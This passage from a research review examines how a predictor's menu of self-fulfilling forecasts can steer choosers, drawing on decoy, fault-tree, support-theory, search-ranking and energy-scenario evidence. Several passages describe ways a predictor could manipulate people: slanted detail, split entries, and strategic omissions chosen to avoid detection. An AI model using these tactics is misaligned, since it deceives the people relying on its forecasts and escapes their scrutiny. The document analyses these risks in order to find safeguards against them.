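Each group had about 22,000 people. In the control group, which was slightly smaller, 60 people bought a car. When the summary had no label, leaving out the car's weaknesses made shoppers somewhat more likely to book an appointment with a dealer but did not significantly change how many bought a car. With an AI label, more than twice as many people bought a car when the summary left out the weaknesses.

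Choi and colleagues think shoppers took the AI's list of weaknesses more seriously because they believed it had gone through many reviews. The results come from conference slides and are based on few purchases. They still suggest that if a predictor mentions weaknesses for only some menu entries, labelling the text as AI-written could make the slant worse. The predictor would have to be required to give a balanced description of every entry.

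Technical fixes for accidental slant have had mixed results too. Alessa and colleagues in San Diego tried 18 methods, and none worked for every model and task. One that did well splits the source into three parts, summarises each separately and gives each about a third of the final length. They designed it for summaries that dwell on the beginning of a text, about 6% of those they tested. Ordinary code could impose a similar template on every menu entry.

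### Adding an inferior option

Marketing researchers call a dominated entry, such as the copy of plan Y with higher fares, a "decoy". They have long reported that adding a decoy makes the option that dominates it more popular.

For *How does LLM use affect decision-making?*, the behavioural research company BIT tested the decoy effect on 3,793 British and American adults in August 2025. Everyone could choose an online magazine subscription for $59 or a print and online subscription for $125. Half also saw the decoy, a print-only subscription for $125.

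Without AI help, the decoy did not make the $125 bundle more popular, contrary to earlier studies. But it did affect people who had to ask a language model a question before choosing. When the decoy was absent, the model tended to warn them that the higher price was a trick to influence them, and steered them to the cheap option. With the decoy present, the model identified it as one, explained that it pushes people towards the bundle, and then recommended the bundle because it was clearly better than the decoy.

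One experiment with an imaginary purchase cannot settle whether decoys work. The groups also became less comparable, because 94% of people without AI help finished the survey, but only 70% of those who had to consult the model did. Still, the model's advice is a reason to be wary of relying on a second AI to protect the chooser, because an adviser can spot a trick, describe it correctly and still be influenced by it.

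The same model did help people avoid some other mistakes. BIT asked participants whether the number of babies born each day in the United States was above or below a random figure, then asked for their own estimate. Raising the random figure from 100 to 50,000 raised the median estimate by about 24,000 among people without AI help, but by only about 2,000 among people who had to consult the model.

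This is relevant to a menu of numbers because reading 0.1 first might lower the founder's own estimate of her chances. But a language model can learn the number of births from its training data, which has no record of how likely this founder is to succeed after hearing 0.9.

Ordinary code can help protect people from decoys. If people have already said they care about journey times and fares, the code can flag any plan that is worse than another on one and no better on the other, though BIT did not test such flags. Flagging a plan is safer than deleting it, because a menu that is supposed to be complete still has to list it.

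### When an AI's shortlist helps

An AI that narrows people's options can also improve their decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game in which they fought a wildfire one tile at a time. The AI scored every burning tile, and players could choose only tiles whose scores were close enough to the best.

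With a well-chosen cut-off, players did about 30% better than people without help and just over 2% better than the AI on its own. Most of the gain therefore came from the AI's scores, but players added a little by choosing within the shortlist.

Straitouri and colleagues could find a good cut-off because they had a clear measure of success and 16,000 games to test different list lengths on. A city that announces one transport plan a decade has neither a clear measure nor repeated trials. The players could also see the tiles they were not allowed to pick, which appeared faded on the map, whereas someone reading a menu of self-fulfilling forecasts usually cannot see what the predictor left out.

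### Stakes and expertise

There is little evidence for the plausible idea that people resist these influences when a decision matters more or when they know the subject well. The bookshop experiment used cheap goods, and the harmful options that Sabour and colleagues tested were imaginary.

The car experiment is the best test of high stakes, because the average car cost about $62,000. Without an AI label, appointments were about 8% higher and purchases about 21% higher when summaries left out weaknesses, but only the difference in appointments was statistically significant. There were so few purchases that even a sizeable effect on them might not have reached significance. The results therefore do not show that wording matters less when people have more to lose, and the difference under the AI label suggests that it can still matter a lot.

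Important decisions often get more time, and more time weakened the effect of the defaults that White and colleagues studied. A council that considers a menu for a month may therefore resist a preselected entry better than a founder who must answer within a minute. But a long deadline only helps if the council spends the time on the decision, rather than reading the menu on the last afternoon.

In the two-box experiments, participants who knew more about AI systems were more likely to take only Box B and give up the certain dollar. Naito and Shirado found this in an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. Knowledge of the subject being decided may instead make people harder to influence. The search experiments deliberately recruited undecided people, and an experienced transport planner might be much harder to sway by changing the order or wording of the options.

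## Experiments on missing entries and unequal detail

An experienced transport planner might also notice sooner than most people that a menu lacks an entry. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested a similar idea on students and car mechanics. A fault tree is a diagram engineers use to work out how a complex system, such as a nuclear power plant, might fail. Each branch is one kind of failure, with its possible causes underneath. The tree in these experiments dealt with a car that won't start.

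### Branches missing from a diagram

The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine and mischief, plus a last entry called "All Other Problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which one group of students saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and another saw one without battery, fuel and engine. All the students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and estimated how many of the delays each entry had caused. The instructions included a warning that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

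Students who saw the full tree blamed starting, ignition and mischief for 39% of the delays and "all other problems" for 8%. Those whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put about 47% under "all other problems", but they put only 14% there.

| Who saw a shortened tree, and what it lacked | "All other problems" if they ignored the gap | Their actual answer | If they fully allowed for the gap |
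|---|---|---|---|
| Students (starting, ignition, mischief) | 13% | 14% | 47% |
| Students (battery, fuel, engine) | 17% | 23% | 61% |
| Mechanics (starting, ignition, mischief) | 10% | 22% | 44% |

The second column shows how people would answer if they divided all 100 delays among the entries they saw, in the same proportions as people who saw the full tree. That would give 43% to the battery, 32% to fuel and 12% to the engine. The first group of students gave 43%, 31% and 12%, almost as if the missing causes did not exist.

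The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience. Slovic and colleagues call them "almost as insensitive as lay persons", which seems a little harsh. The mechanics made about a third of the adjustment needed to allow fully for the missing branches, while students with the same tree made about 4% of it. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the shortened one, so the comparison is rough. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, though they still didn't allow fully for the missing branches.

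A second study by the original researchers found the same pattern. People who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall chance that a car would fail to start.

That result applies to how a predictor describes each entry on a menu. Suppose city officials read a list of things that could go wrong with a transport plan. If the predictor leaves out half of them and ends the list with "other risks", the officials may conclude that the plan is safer than it is. They may also not notice that the list is incomplete, since removing large parts of the car diagram had little effect on how complete people judged it to be.

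The results apply less directly to entries missing from the menu itself, because the participants were estimating causes, not choosing among outcomes. If the results do carry over, choosers will order too few further searches. Suppose there is a 47% chance that a better outcome is missing from the menu, and the chooser puts it at 14%. If a search that would find the outcome uses resources worth 30% of what the outcome would add, she should order the search, but she won't. Similarly, sceptical buyers can force sellers to disclose everything only if they notice when a seller hasn't disclosed something.

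### Why people overlook the gap

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) set out to test three explanations, which they call availability, ambiguity and credibility. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and separately watched people come up with causes of a fault.

The first explanation is that the missing causes don't come to mind. The second is that people are unsure where a cause belongs. For instance, a student whose tree has no starting-system branch might count a dead starter motor as a battery problem, which would add to the battery's share without the student having forgotten anything. The third is that people assume whoever drew the tree would have included anything important.

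Each explanation implies a different danger for menus. If people don't think of missing outcomes, any short menu is risky, whoever wrote it. If people are unsure what belongs under each entry, a vague one such as "shops mostly in the north" may seem to cover plans that it doesn't. And if people trust the author to be thorough, they could overlook larger omissions by a highly trusted predictor than by a psychologist showing them a diagram.

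Decision analysts have found a fourth tendency, which is that people lean towards giving every entry on a list an equal share, so how someone divides up the possibilities affects the answers. With four entries, an equal share is 25%, and a compromise between that and the correct 44%, 47% or 61% would never fall below 25%. All three groups in the car experiment gave less than 25%, so this tendency can't fully explain their answers. But it may help to explain another finding by Fischhoff and colleagues, that people thought a branch more important when the tree showed it as two branches.

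### Breaking an event into parts

In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of "support", written s, which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

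Naming the parts of an event, which psychologists call unpacking it, can make the event seem more probable by reminding people of cases they had overlooked or by making those cases more prominent. For example, people think "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" is a more probable cause of death than "homicide", although the two are the same. The estimate can rise further when people judge each part separately and their answers are added up.

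Under the theory, judged probabilities add up to 100% when there are only two possibilities, but they can add up to more when there are three or more. Suppose three candidates for a job each have a support of 10, but "one of the other two" has a support of only 15 because people don't think about both rivals in full. Each candidate then seems to have a 40% chance, for a total of 120%.

People might be treating the extra detail as a hint from the researcher. To check this, the researchers let each person's own phone number set the question. Somebody whose number ended in 3, for example, estimated what share of couples have three children. The digit was arbitrary, so it couldn't be a hint, but the estimates still added up to more than 100%.

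Other experimenters have found that listing the ways a patient might survive makes survival seem more likely. They have reported similar effects for product failures and trial verdicts.

Tversky and Koehler found a smaller effect when people estimated frequencies, such as how many cases out of 100, than when they estimated probabilities. Designers could therefore reduce the effect by wording forecasts as frequencies. That would not be enough to make people notice omissions, because the students with the shortened fault trees already gave their answers as delays per 100.

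Later experiments found that unpacking an event into unusual parts can instead make it seem less likely, perhaps because people then think about weak examples rather than the typical ones they would have thought of unprompted. A council that reads that new shops will fill up "because of a chess festival or for some other reason" may well become less confident that they will. So a predictor could add detail to make an outcome seem more or less likely.

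### Outcomes that are easy to imagine

Detail also makes an outcome easier to picture. Slovic and colleagues describe the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event likely if examples are easy to imagine or recall. In one study, students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, estimated how many people in the United States died each year from various causes. They estimated 564 deaths from tornadoes, when the true figure was 99. They also estimated 5,582 deaths from homicide and 1,476 from diabetes, although diabetes killed about twice as many people as homicide.

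These mistakes in estimating deaths resemble the pattern of newspaper coverage. Over alternate months of one year, two newspapers on opposite coasts together reported 486 deaths from homicide and one from diabetes. After allowing for the true death rates, the correlation between people's estimates and the number of deaths reported was 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other. This doesn't prove that the coverage caused the mistakes, because newspapers may print what their readers already care about.

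Slovic and colleagues add that just discussing an unlikely hazard may make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence shows. In their example, leading scientists raised the remote risk of contamination by organisms created in recombinant DNA research, and soon regretted it as public debate moved on to more and more frightening scenarios. A predictor could use the same effect to steer the founder away from 0.9. It could write a page about a lawsuit with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, state that figure correctly, and still leave her worried.

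A detailed story can seem more probable than a simpler statement it includes. This is a logical mistake, since "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone, but people have made it in experiments on tasks ranging from medical prognosis to decisions about risky bets.

### A sentence against a page

Suppose a town council's menu has two entries, new shops in the north and new shops in the south. Whichever it announces, the shops will have a 60% chance of being full within five years. The predictor describes the south in one sentence and the north in a page. The council members don't see the 60% figure and have to judge the chances for themselves.

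The table applies support theory with invented numbers.

| What the entry describes | Support for "full" | Support for "not full" | Judged chance that the shops fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither outcome in detail | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| Three ways the shops could fill | 9 | 4 | 69% |
| Three ways they could stay empty | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| Both lists | 9 | 6 | 60% |

If the page lists three ways the northern shops could fill, the north seems to have a 69% chance and the south a 60% chance. If the predictor also lists possible failures in the southern entry, the gap widens from nine percentage points to nineteen. Both gaps can appear even if every statement on the menu is true.

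The page could instead tell a story in steps. A tram line opens, students move in, cafés follow them, and then the shops fill. If each step has an 85% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole sequence has a 52% chance. The other eight points of the 60% chance that the shops fill come from all the other ways that could happen. The story is therefore less probable than "the shops fill" alone, even if it makes the north more convincing.

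The effect would probably be smaller with a real menu, because people in these experiments had to make their own estimates, and a real menu would print 60% beside both entries. The extra page would then matter most for things the menu gives no number for, such as how pleasant the new district will be.

In the car experiments, Fischhoff and colleagues also found that adding detail to the tree changed people's judgments only slightly, while splitting a branch in two had a clearer effect. A predictor might therefore get the council to take the north more seriously by listing "north, near the station" and "north, by the river" as separate entries than by describing one of them at greater length.

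Splitting an entry could also backfire when a group votes and the entry with the most votes wins. If five of nine councillors want the shops in the north and four want them in the south, a single northern entry wins. If there are two northern entries and the five divide three to two between them, the south wins with four votes.

### Omissions in AI answers

AI systems also leave out facts when nobody intends to mislead. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) studies chatbots that omit facts relevant to a decision because of preferences they have stored about the user. To test whether these omissions led to worse decisions, the researchers had a second AI model play a non-expert who read the chatbot's reply and made a plan. A third model judged whether the plan was harmful or uninformed.

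The simulated readers made harmful plans in 20% of cases in the comparison condition and in 20% to 23% of cases in the others. The researchers had predicted more harmful plans in two conditions but found a significant increase in only one (23%, p = 0.04). Even when answers were only a few words long, the readers' plans were rarely worse. According to *Remembered as Brief*, the reader model filled the gaps from its own knowledge and became less confident when an answer was very short.

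Human readers may not have that knowledge, and the researchers leave open how well people would do. Omissions are also harder to notice in a menu than in a very short answer. A five-word answer is obviously incomplete, but a ten-page menu with one outcome missing looks much like a complete one.

Experiments with people have mostly tested what a summary emphasises, which is similar to omission but not the same. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search pages about four publicly debated topics. Some pages had no AI summary, and others had one that emphasised either benefits or harms. People who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy views closer to its position than people who saw none did. The effect depended partly on how familiar people were with the topic and how much they trusted AI in general. Participants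 also found the summary more useful when it emphasised harms to health.

The car-sales experiment comes closer to testing omission, because some of its summaries left out a car's weaknesses altogether. Leaving them out clearly raised sales only under an AI label.

People may also underestimate how much a summary has affected them. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants ranked AI summaries below user reviews and said they sided with the reviews when the two disagreed. But the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it first, and it often influenced people who had marked it as unhelpful. If choosers react to a menu in the same way, asking them afterwards whether the descriptions swayed them would reveal little. Telling them to be sceptical might not help, because the participants in this study were already sceptical of the summaries.

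### A spare entry, equal templates and people's own lists

Ending the menu with "something else" did not fully correct for missing entries in the fault-tree experiments. Every tree had an "All Other Problems" entry, and the instructions warned that the list was probably incomplete, but the students still gave that entry less than half the share it should have received. The experiments don't show how people would have done without the entry, so it may have helped a little.

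According to support theory, naming the parts of an event makes it seem more likely. If so, a menu entry that reads "something else, such as a plan with lower fares, a plan that closes streets to cars, or a plan that nobody has thought of" should get more attention than one that reads only "something else". Designers could also print a track record beside the entry, for example that searchers later found a better outcome for one menu in five. Both ideas would need testing on menus.

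Another remedy is to use the same template for every description, with equal space for ways to succeed and ways to fail. In the last row of the shop table, listing both brings the judged chance back to 60%, but the numbers in that row were chosen to balance. In practice, one vivid failure may add more support than three dull successes, and an unusual example may even lower support. Equal length doesn't guarantee an equal effect, and someone still has to choose the examples.

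A template also leaves the same gaps in every entry. If it has no heading for fares, comparing entries won't reveal that fares are missing.

Training the choosers is a third possibility. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment on overconfidence in which people said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. One group gave odds longer than 50 to 1 for more than half of their answers. Another group first heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and on matching their confidence to their accuracy. They gave odds of 50 to 1 or longer for only about a third of their answers, but 17% of those answers were wrong, when about 2% should have been. A lecture on missing entries might have a similarly partial effect.

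Designers could also ask people to write down their own options before they see the menu. This should help most if people overlook missing outcomes because they don't come to mind. *First Impressions* makes a related suggestion, that software should prompt people to think about how an AI summary has affected their decision. Neither that paper nor the fault-tree experiments tested whether writing a list first protects people from an incomplete menu.

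Unlike a general warning, writing options down turns a vague suspicion into a question that somebody can check. A chooser who has written "free buses" can ask what would happen if the city announced free buses, and learn from one answer whether that outcome belongs on the menu.

But people's own lists have gaps too. Slovic and colleagues cite research in which flood plain residents found it hard to imagine floods worse than any they had seen. Experts also miss possibilities. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran close together. People who list futures from experience will tend to leave out unfamiliar ones, which may be the most valuable entries on a menu.

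If the predictor sees the chooser's list before it writes the menu, it learns which omissions she would notice and can leave out something else. Designers should therefore keep her list from the predictor until the menu is final.

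## Published sets of forecasts outside the laboratory

Some organisations already publish several scenarios for the future side by side, and readers have campaigned to restore a missing one. The clearest case is the World Energy Outlook, an annual report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. The IEA selects the scenarios, governments and companies use them to plan, and people have argued for years about whether the list influences the future it describes. However, the report isn't a menu of self-fulfilling forecasts, because nobody has shown that any of its scenarios would come true if people planned around it.

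### An energy scenario that disappeared and came back

The Outlook used to include a Current Policies Scenario, in which governments keep their existing laws and add none. The IEA left it out of the 2020 edition and brought it back in 2025. In between, the most cautious long-term scenario was the Stated Policies Scenario, which also includes plans that governments have announced and backed with detailed measures.

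Omitting the Current Policies Scenario probably narrowed the range of the published scenarios. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2020* (2020), a set of questions and answers about that edition, says that oil demand stopped growing within ten years in the edition's scenarios. The Irish Times' *Oil and gas demand to rise for 25 years without global change* (2025) reports that when the Current Policies Scenario returned, it showed demand rising from 100 million barrels a day in 2024 to 113 million. Readers in 2020 could have taken the agreement between scenarios as evidence about future oil demand, though it may have resulted partly from which scenarios the IEA included.

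The IEA and its critics explain the removal differently. The IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2025) attributes it to upheaval in markets and policy during the pandemic. In a letter obtained by Axios (2024), the agency's head, Fatih Birol, reasoned that a scenario that ignores announced plans is not neutral about policy. According to The Irish Times, campaigners had complained that the scenario understated the growth of renewable energy. In the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairmen Guthrie, Latta*, two leading Republicans say the IEA gave in to activists who wanted to discourage investment in oil and gas. These explanations could all be partly true.

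People also disagree about why it came back. In July 2025, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the United States would either reform the IEA or withdraw its support. The US pays 14% of the agency's budget. The IEA denied acting under pressure. It said the outlook had become more uncertain and its member governments were interested in multiple scenarios.

These readers had two advantages over somebody who receives a predictor's menu. Some of them help to fund the IEA, and they knew the Current Policies Scenario was missing because earlier editions had included it. If the IEA had never published that scenario, fewer people would have thought to ask for it.

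Another dispute is about which scenario, if any, counts as "business as usual". The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Barrasso Issues Report on the International Energy Agency* (2024) calls for a business-as-usual reference case. The IEA says readers should not treat the restored scenario as one, because it assumes that obstacles such as poor infrastructure will slow technologies that are already spreading. Bousso's *IEA’s bullish oil outlook is a nod to Trump* (2025) notes that the scenario holds electric cars at about 15% of sales in countries such as the United States and India. The campaign group Oil Change International, in a statement published as Common Dreams' *WEO shows oil and coal still set to peak* (2025), instead applies the label to the Stated Policies Scenario, although the IEA had rejected that use of it in 2020.

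The figures an author emphasises can also make entries look similar or different. Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026) describes the 2026 edition, in which electricity supplies 28% of the energy people use in 2035 under current policies and 29% under stated policies. The two scenarios are almost the same on that measure, but they lead to about 2.9°C and 2.5°C of warming by 2100, which is a large difference.

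### Whether the scenarios changed investment

Both sides believe the Outlook affects investment, but in opposite directions. Oil Change International (2021) argues that the IEA's scenarios direct money into fossil fuels, and that this investment locks in the high demand the scenarios project. The two House Republicans say projections of an early peak in demand "deterred investments" in oil and gas. They also call those projections incorrect, although they were writing in 2025 and the IEA expected the peak by 2030.

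Other experts deny that the Outlook has this much influence. Axios' *IEA's reports spark a metaphysical debate over the energy future* (2019) describes a letter in which scientists, investors and former officials asked the IEA to make a climate-friendly scenario its central one. Morgan Bazilian, a professor at the Colorado School of Mines, called the letter a "misallocation of blame", and a former member of the Outlook team said it was utterly wrong to blame the report for governments' failure to act. The IEA said its main scenario reflects existing policy.

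The evidence that the scenarios affect decisions is mostly anecdotal. When the Biden administration paused approvals of new gas export projects, a senior energy official defended the decision by citing the IEA's projection that demand would peak. This shows that officials use the scenarios in arguments, but the administration might have made the same decision without them.

The history of solar power counts against the strongest version of the claim. Energy Monitor quotes the researcher Sven Teske, who says the IEA played down solar and wind for a decade and so held the industry back. But the IEA acknowledges that solar and wind grew far faster than many of its projections had indicated. Low projections therefore didn't keep growth low, although growth might have been even faster if the IEA had published higher ones.

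Even if the Outlook does affect investment, its scenarios may not be self-fulfilling. Projections of 100 and 113 million barrels of oil a day could both be self-fulfilling only if publishing the higher figure instead of the lower raised actual demand by the full 13 million barrels. If it raised demand by only 2 million, the IEA would have considerable influence over the oil market, but at most one of the projections could be self-fulfilling.

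A high projection of oil demand could also lower demand by persuading governments to tax oil, even as it persuades companies to drill. The IEA says that it has used its main scenario to show why governments need stronger policies. Nobody seems to have measured the effect on either demand or drilling.

Comparing investment before and after the 2020 edition would not show whether leaving out the scenario affected it, because the pandemic and the war in Ukraine changed energy markets while the scenario was missing. The IEA also assigns no probabilities to its scenarios, so no one can check their calibration against later events.

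### A worst case with the wrong label

Climate scientists have had a similar dispute about RCP8.5, a pathway of very high greenhouse gas emissions used to model future damage. The 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, explains that people often called this pathway "business as usual", which suggested that it was likely if society made no concerted effort to cut emissions. Several researchers had criticised it for assuming a dramatic expansion of coal use.

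In 2020, Hausfather and Glen Peters urged people to stop treating the worst-case emissions pathway, RCP8.5, as the most likely outcome. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, defended the pathway because it came within 1% of total historical emissions and was the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. Critics replied that, by the same method, two newer and lower pathways matched near-term emissions much better than the updated version of RCP8.5. Matching past emissions is also a weak test of RCP8.5, because scientists mainly doubted its assumptions about later decades.

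Most of the people in this dispute now agree that the RCP 8.5 emissions pathway should not be called "business as usual". Climate Matters' *RCP-8.5* quotes a 2022 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which says that such pathways are useful for exploring high-end risks but should not be presented as business as usual. The Center for Progressive Reform's *RCP 8.5 Is Fine, Actually* still defends using the pathway to study local impacts, but accepts that its emissions are unlikely.

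The new label presented the pathway as an extreme case instead of an apparent default, but changed none of its numbers. The experiments on defaults suggest that this could matter to people who don't study the numbers. However, RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, was happy to drop the old term but did not think the change was very substantive.

It is also unclear whether publishing the pathway affected emissions, because emissions since then fit two accounts. Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5* reports that van Vuuren and colleagues now call emissions that high implausible, because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and recent emissions have been lower. If fear of RCP8.5 helped to bring about those policies, publishing it helped to make it false. Others say that the pathway was never plausible, in which case publishing it may have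 made no difference.

### Central banks and alternative paths

Inflation is more likely to have several self-fulfilling forecasts. Workers who expect high inflation ask for higher wages, and firms that expect higher costs raise their prices. Central banks try to influence these expectations by publishing forecasts, and more of them now also publish alternatives.

The Bank for International Settlements surveyed the practices of 25 central banks in *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026). The share publishing alternative scenarios rose from about 25% before the pandemic to about 45% in 2025. Almost 75% published fan charts, which show one central forecast surrounded by a band of possible errors.

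A fan chart works badly when the future could take two very different paths. In 2021 and 2022, for example, a burst of inflation might have faded by itself or set off a spiral of rising wages and prices. A chart centred on the average of those paths would emphasise an outcome in between that nobody particularly expected. Similarly, a forecast of 0.5 with a wide band around it would not show the founder that a forecast of either 0.1 or 0.9 would come true.

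Alternative scenarios avoid this problem, but the central bank chooses them. Banks rarely publish more than one or two at a time, so they can draw attention to some risks and away from others that matter just as much. They also usually decide how severe each scenario is.

Central banks can also choose which scenario to publish, because interest rates and inflation affect each other. The Bank for International Settlements gives the example of a surge in demand that would raise inflation by two percentage points over two years if nothing else changed. If the central bank responds by raising interest rates, inflation rises by only half as much. A bank could therefore publish an alarming scenario or a mild one about the same surge, and both would accurately describe what its model predicts. Many banks assume that interest rates follow the path in their main forecast rather than predict their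 own response.

A central bank can also make part of its forecast come true, because it sets the interest rate. Banks that publish a forecast path for their own rate may find it hard to deviate from it later, since doing so could make them look unable to predict their own decisions. This gives them some reason to follow the forecast even when conditions have changed, and may be one reason why few banks publish such a path.

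Central-bank forecasts can change what people expect. In early 2023, when inflation was high, Nghiem, Dräger and Dalloul (2024) surveyed 4,000 German households and randomly assigned them different kinds of information, such as the European Central Bank's inflation target, a statement by its president or a projection of future inflation. The projections did most to anchor people's medium-term expectations, and the effects were especially strong among people who trusted the central bank or knew more about finance.

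*ECB visitors* (Jung, Mongelli and Scherf, 2025) reports a field experiment in which talking to central bankers also brought visitors' expectations closer to the target. Here the people most likely to change their expectations were those who knew little about monetary policy. The difference from the German survey may arise because visitors can ask about anything they don't understand, whereas survey participants have to interpret a number alone.

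Both experiments measured expectations rather than the inflation that followed. Neither offered people several alternative forecasts, so they don't show how people react to a choice of paths. The result about trust is still relevant, because people who trust a forecaster more are likely to react more strongly to its forecasts. Several forecasts can each come true only if people react strongly, so the problem of multiple self-fulfilling forecasts may arise with a highly trusted predictor but not with a less trusted one.

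### Search results in random order

The best field evidence on the order of entries comes from web searches. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that sometimes rearranged their search results. The extension chose the arrangement at random for each search and worked so quickly that participants did not see the original order. Between September 2023 and January 2024, it recorded 45,625 usable clicks, nearly all on Google.

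In Google's normal order, people clicked the first result 43% of the time. When the extension swapped the first two results, people clicked the original first result 24% of the time.

| Change to the page | Share of its clicks that the first result lost |
|---|---|
| Moved down one place | 44% |
| Moved down two places | about 63% |
| Shopping box added | 23% |
| Advertisements and shopping box added | 44% |
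| Moved down one place, with both added | 66% |

The last three rows cover only searches where Google normally shows a shopping box, about 3% of the total. The extension could not add anything to a page, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues measured these effects by hiding the boxes and advertisements from some people.

They also found something close to a set of self-fulfilling forecasts. If we read each ranking as a forecast of which result people will click most, every order they tested came true on average, because whichever result was first got the most clicks. A search engine that checked its ranking only by counting clicks would therefore have confirmed any of these orders.

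The orders were not equally good, however. Google's usual first result got more clicks in first place than other results did when they were moved there, which suggests that it was more relevant. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues could see this only because they had tried several orders at random. A company that always used one order could not make this comparison, just as a city never learns how a rejected plan would have turned out.

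These results come from a small group of people whom the researchers recruited personally and told about the study's purpose. To limit the effect of that knowledge, the researchers discarded each person's clicks from the first four days. A click is also a much smaller commitment than a transport plan, since anyone who dislikes a page can go back and try another.

Position matters less in some other settings. *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (2025) uses hotel listings that Expedia sorted at random. In its fitted model, moving a hotel from first place to second lowers the odds of a click by about 6%, and moving it to tenth lowers them by about 32%. Hotel shoppers may rely less on order because they can compare prices, while people searching the web often want just one good page. *Performative Power* (2022) cites an observational study of search advertisements in which the top slot got about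 21% more clicks than the next one.

AI systems that choose sources may behave differently again. *CITECHOICE* (2026) tested whether AI search agents were more likely to cite a document when it came higher in a list of five. In an exploratory round, swapping documents four places apart changed the citation rate by 30 percentage points, but that estimate came from only ten pairs. The effects were close to zero in a later test on new pairs, so the early estimate is unreliable.

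Auditors can also use a random swap to measure a predictor's power. *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains that a company's power over users is at least as large as the measured effect of any one action available to it. If swapping two entries on a menu changes choosers' picks by ten percentage points, the predictor can influence them by at least that much. Its influence may be far greater if it combines the swap with other changes, as happened with advertisements and boxes in the search experiment.

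Election officials have long had to deal with the effect of name order on votes. California draws the letters of the alphabet at random to decide the order of candidates' names on the ballot. This prevents officials from favouring a candidate, but whoever comes first may still benefit. Some places rotate the names between districts so that each candidate is sometimes at the top. Rotation would also suit a menu with many choosers better than a single draw, because it shares out any advantage of coming first, as separate shuffles do for a council.

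The list may also be getting shorter. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) examines 2.8 million search results from 2024 and 2025 and finds that AI answers were less varied than traditional results in every category of information. Someone who reads one AI answer instead of a page of links sees fewer alternatives, and the order of the links matters less if they never look at them.

### What a missing entry would have done

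Researchers can measure the effect of an omission if they know what is missing and can put it back. *Out of Site* (2019) describes a small study in which a browser extension silently removed Wikipedia links from Google's results. The researchers compared searches with and without the links and found that search performance dropped substantially in many cases.

Adding an entry can also have large effects. *Market or Markets?* (2024) summarises a natural experiment by Edelman and Lai, in which small differences in search wording determined whether Google showed its own flight service. When the service appeared, paid clicks to travel agencies rose by 65% and unpaid clicks fell by 55%.

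Researchers can't make this kind of comparison with energy scenarios. Google handles a vast number of searches, so researchers can show an entry to some people and hide it from others. The IEA publishes one Outlook for the whole world, and nobody can observe how the same years would have gone if it had included the Current Policies Scenario. Even a perfect record of what investors did would therefore not show whether the missing scenario would have fulfilled itself.

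Smaller forecasts would be easier to test. Suppose a planning agency advises 200 towns on where new shops might open, and has found three self-fulfilling forecasts for each town. It could show all three to half of the towns, chosen at random, and only two to the rest. Comparing what the councils in each group announced, and where shops then opened, would measure the average effect of leaving out a forecast. The agency would have to withhold a possibly better option from 100 towns, and it could only test the omission of forecasts it had already found.
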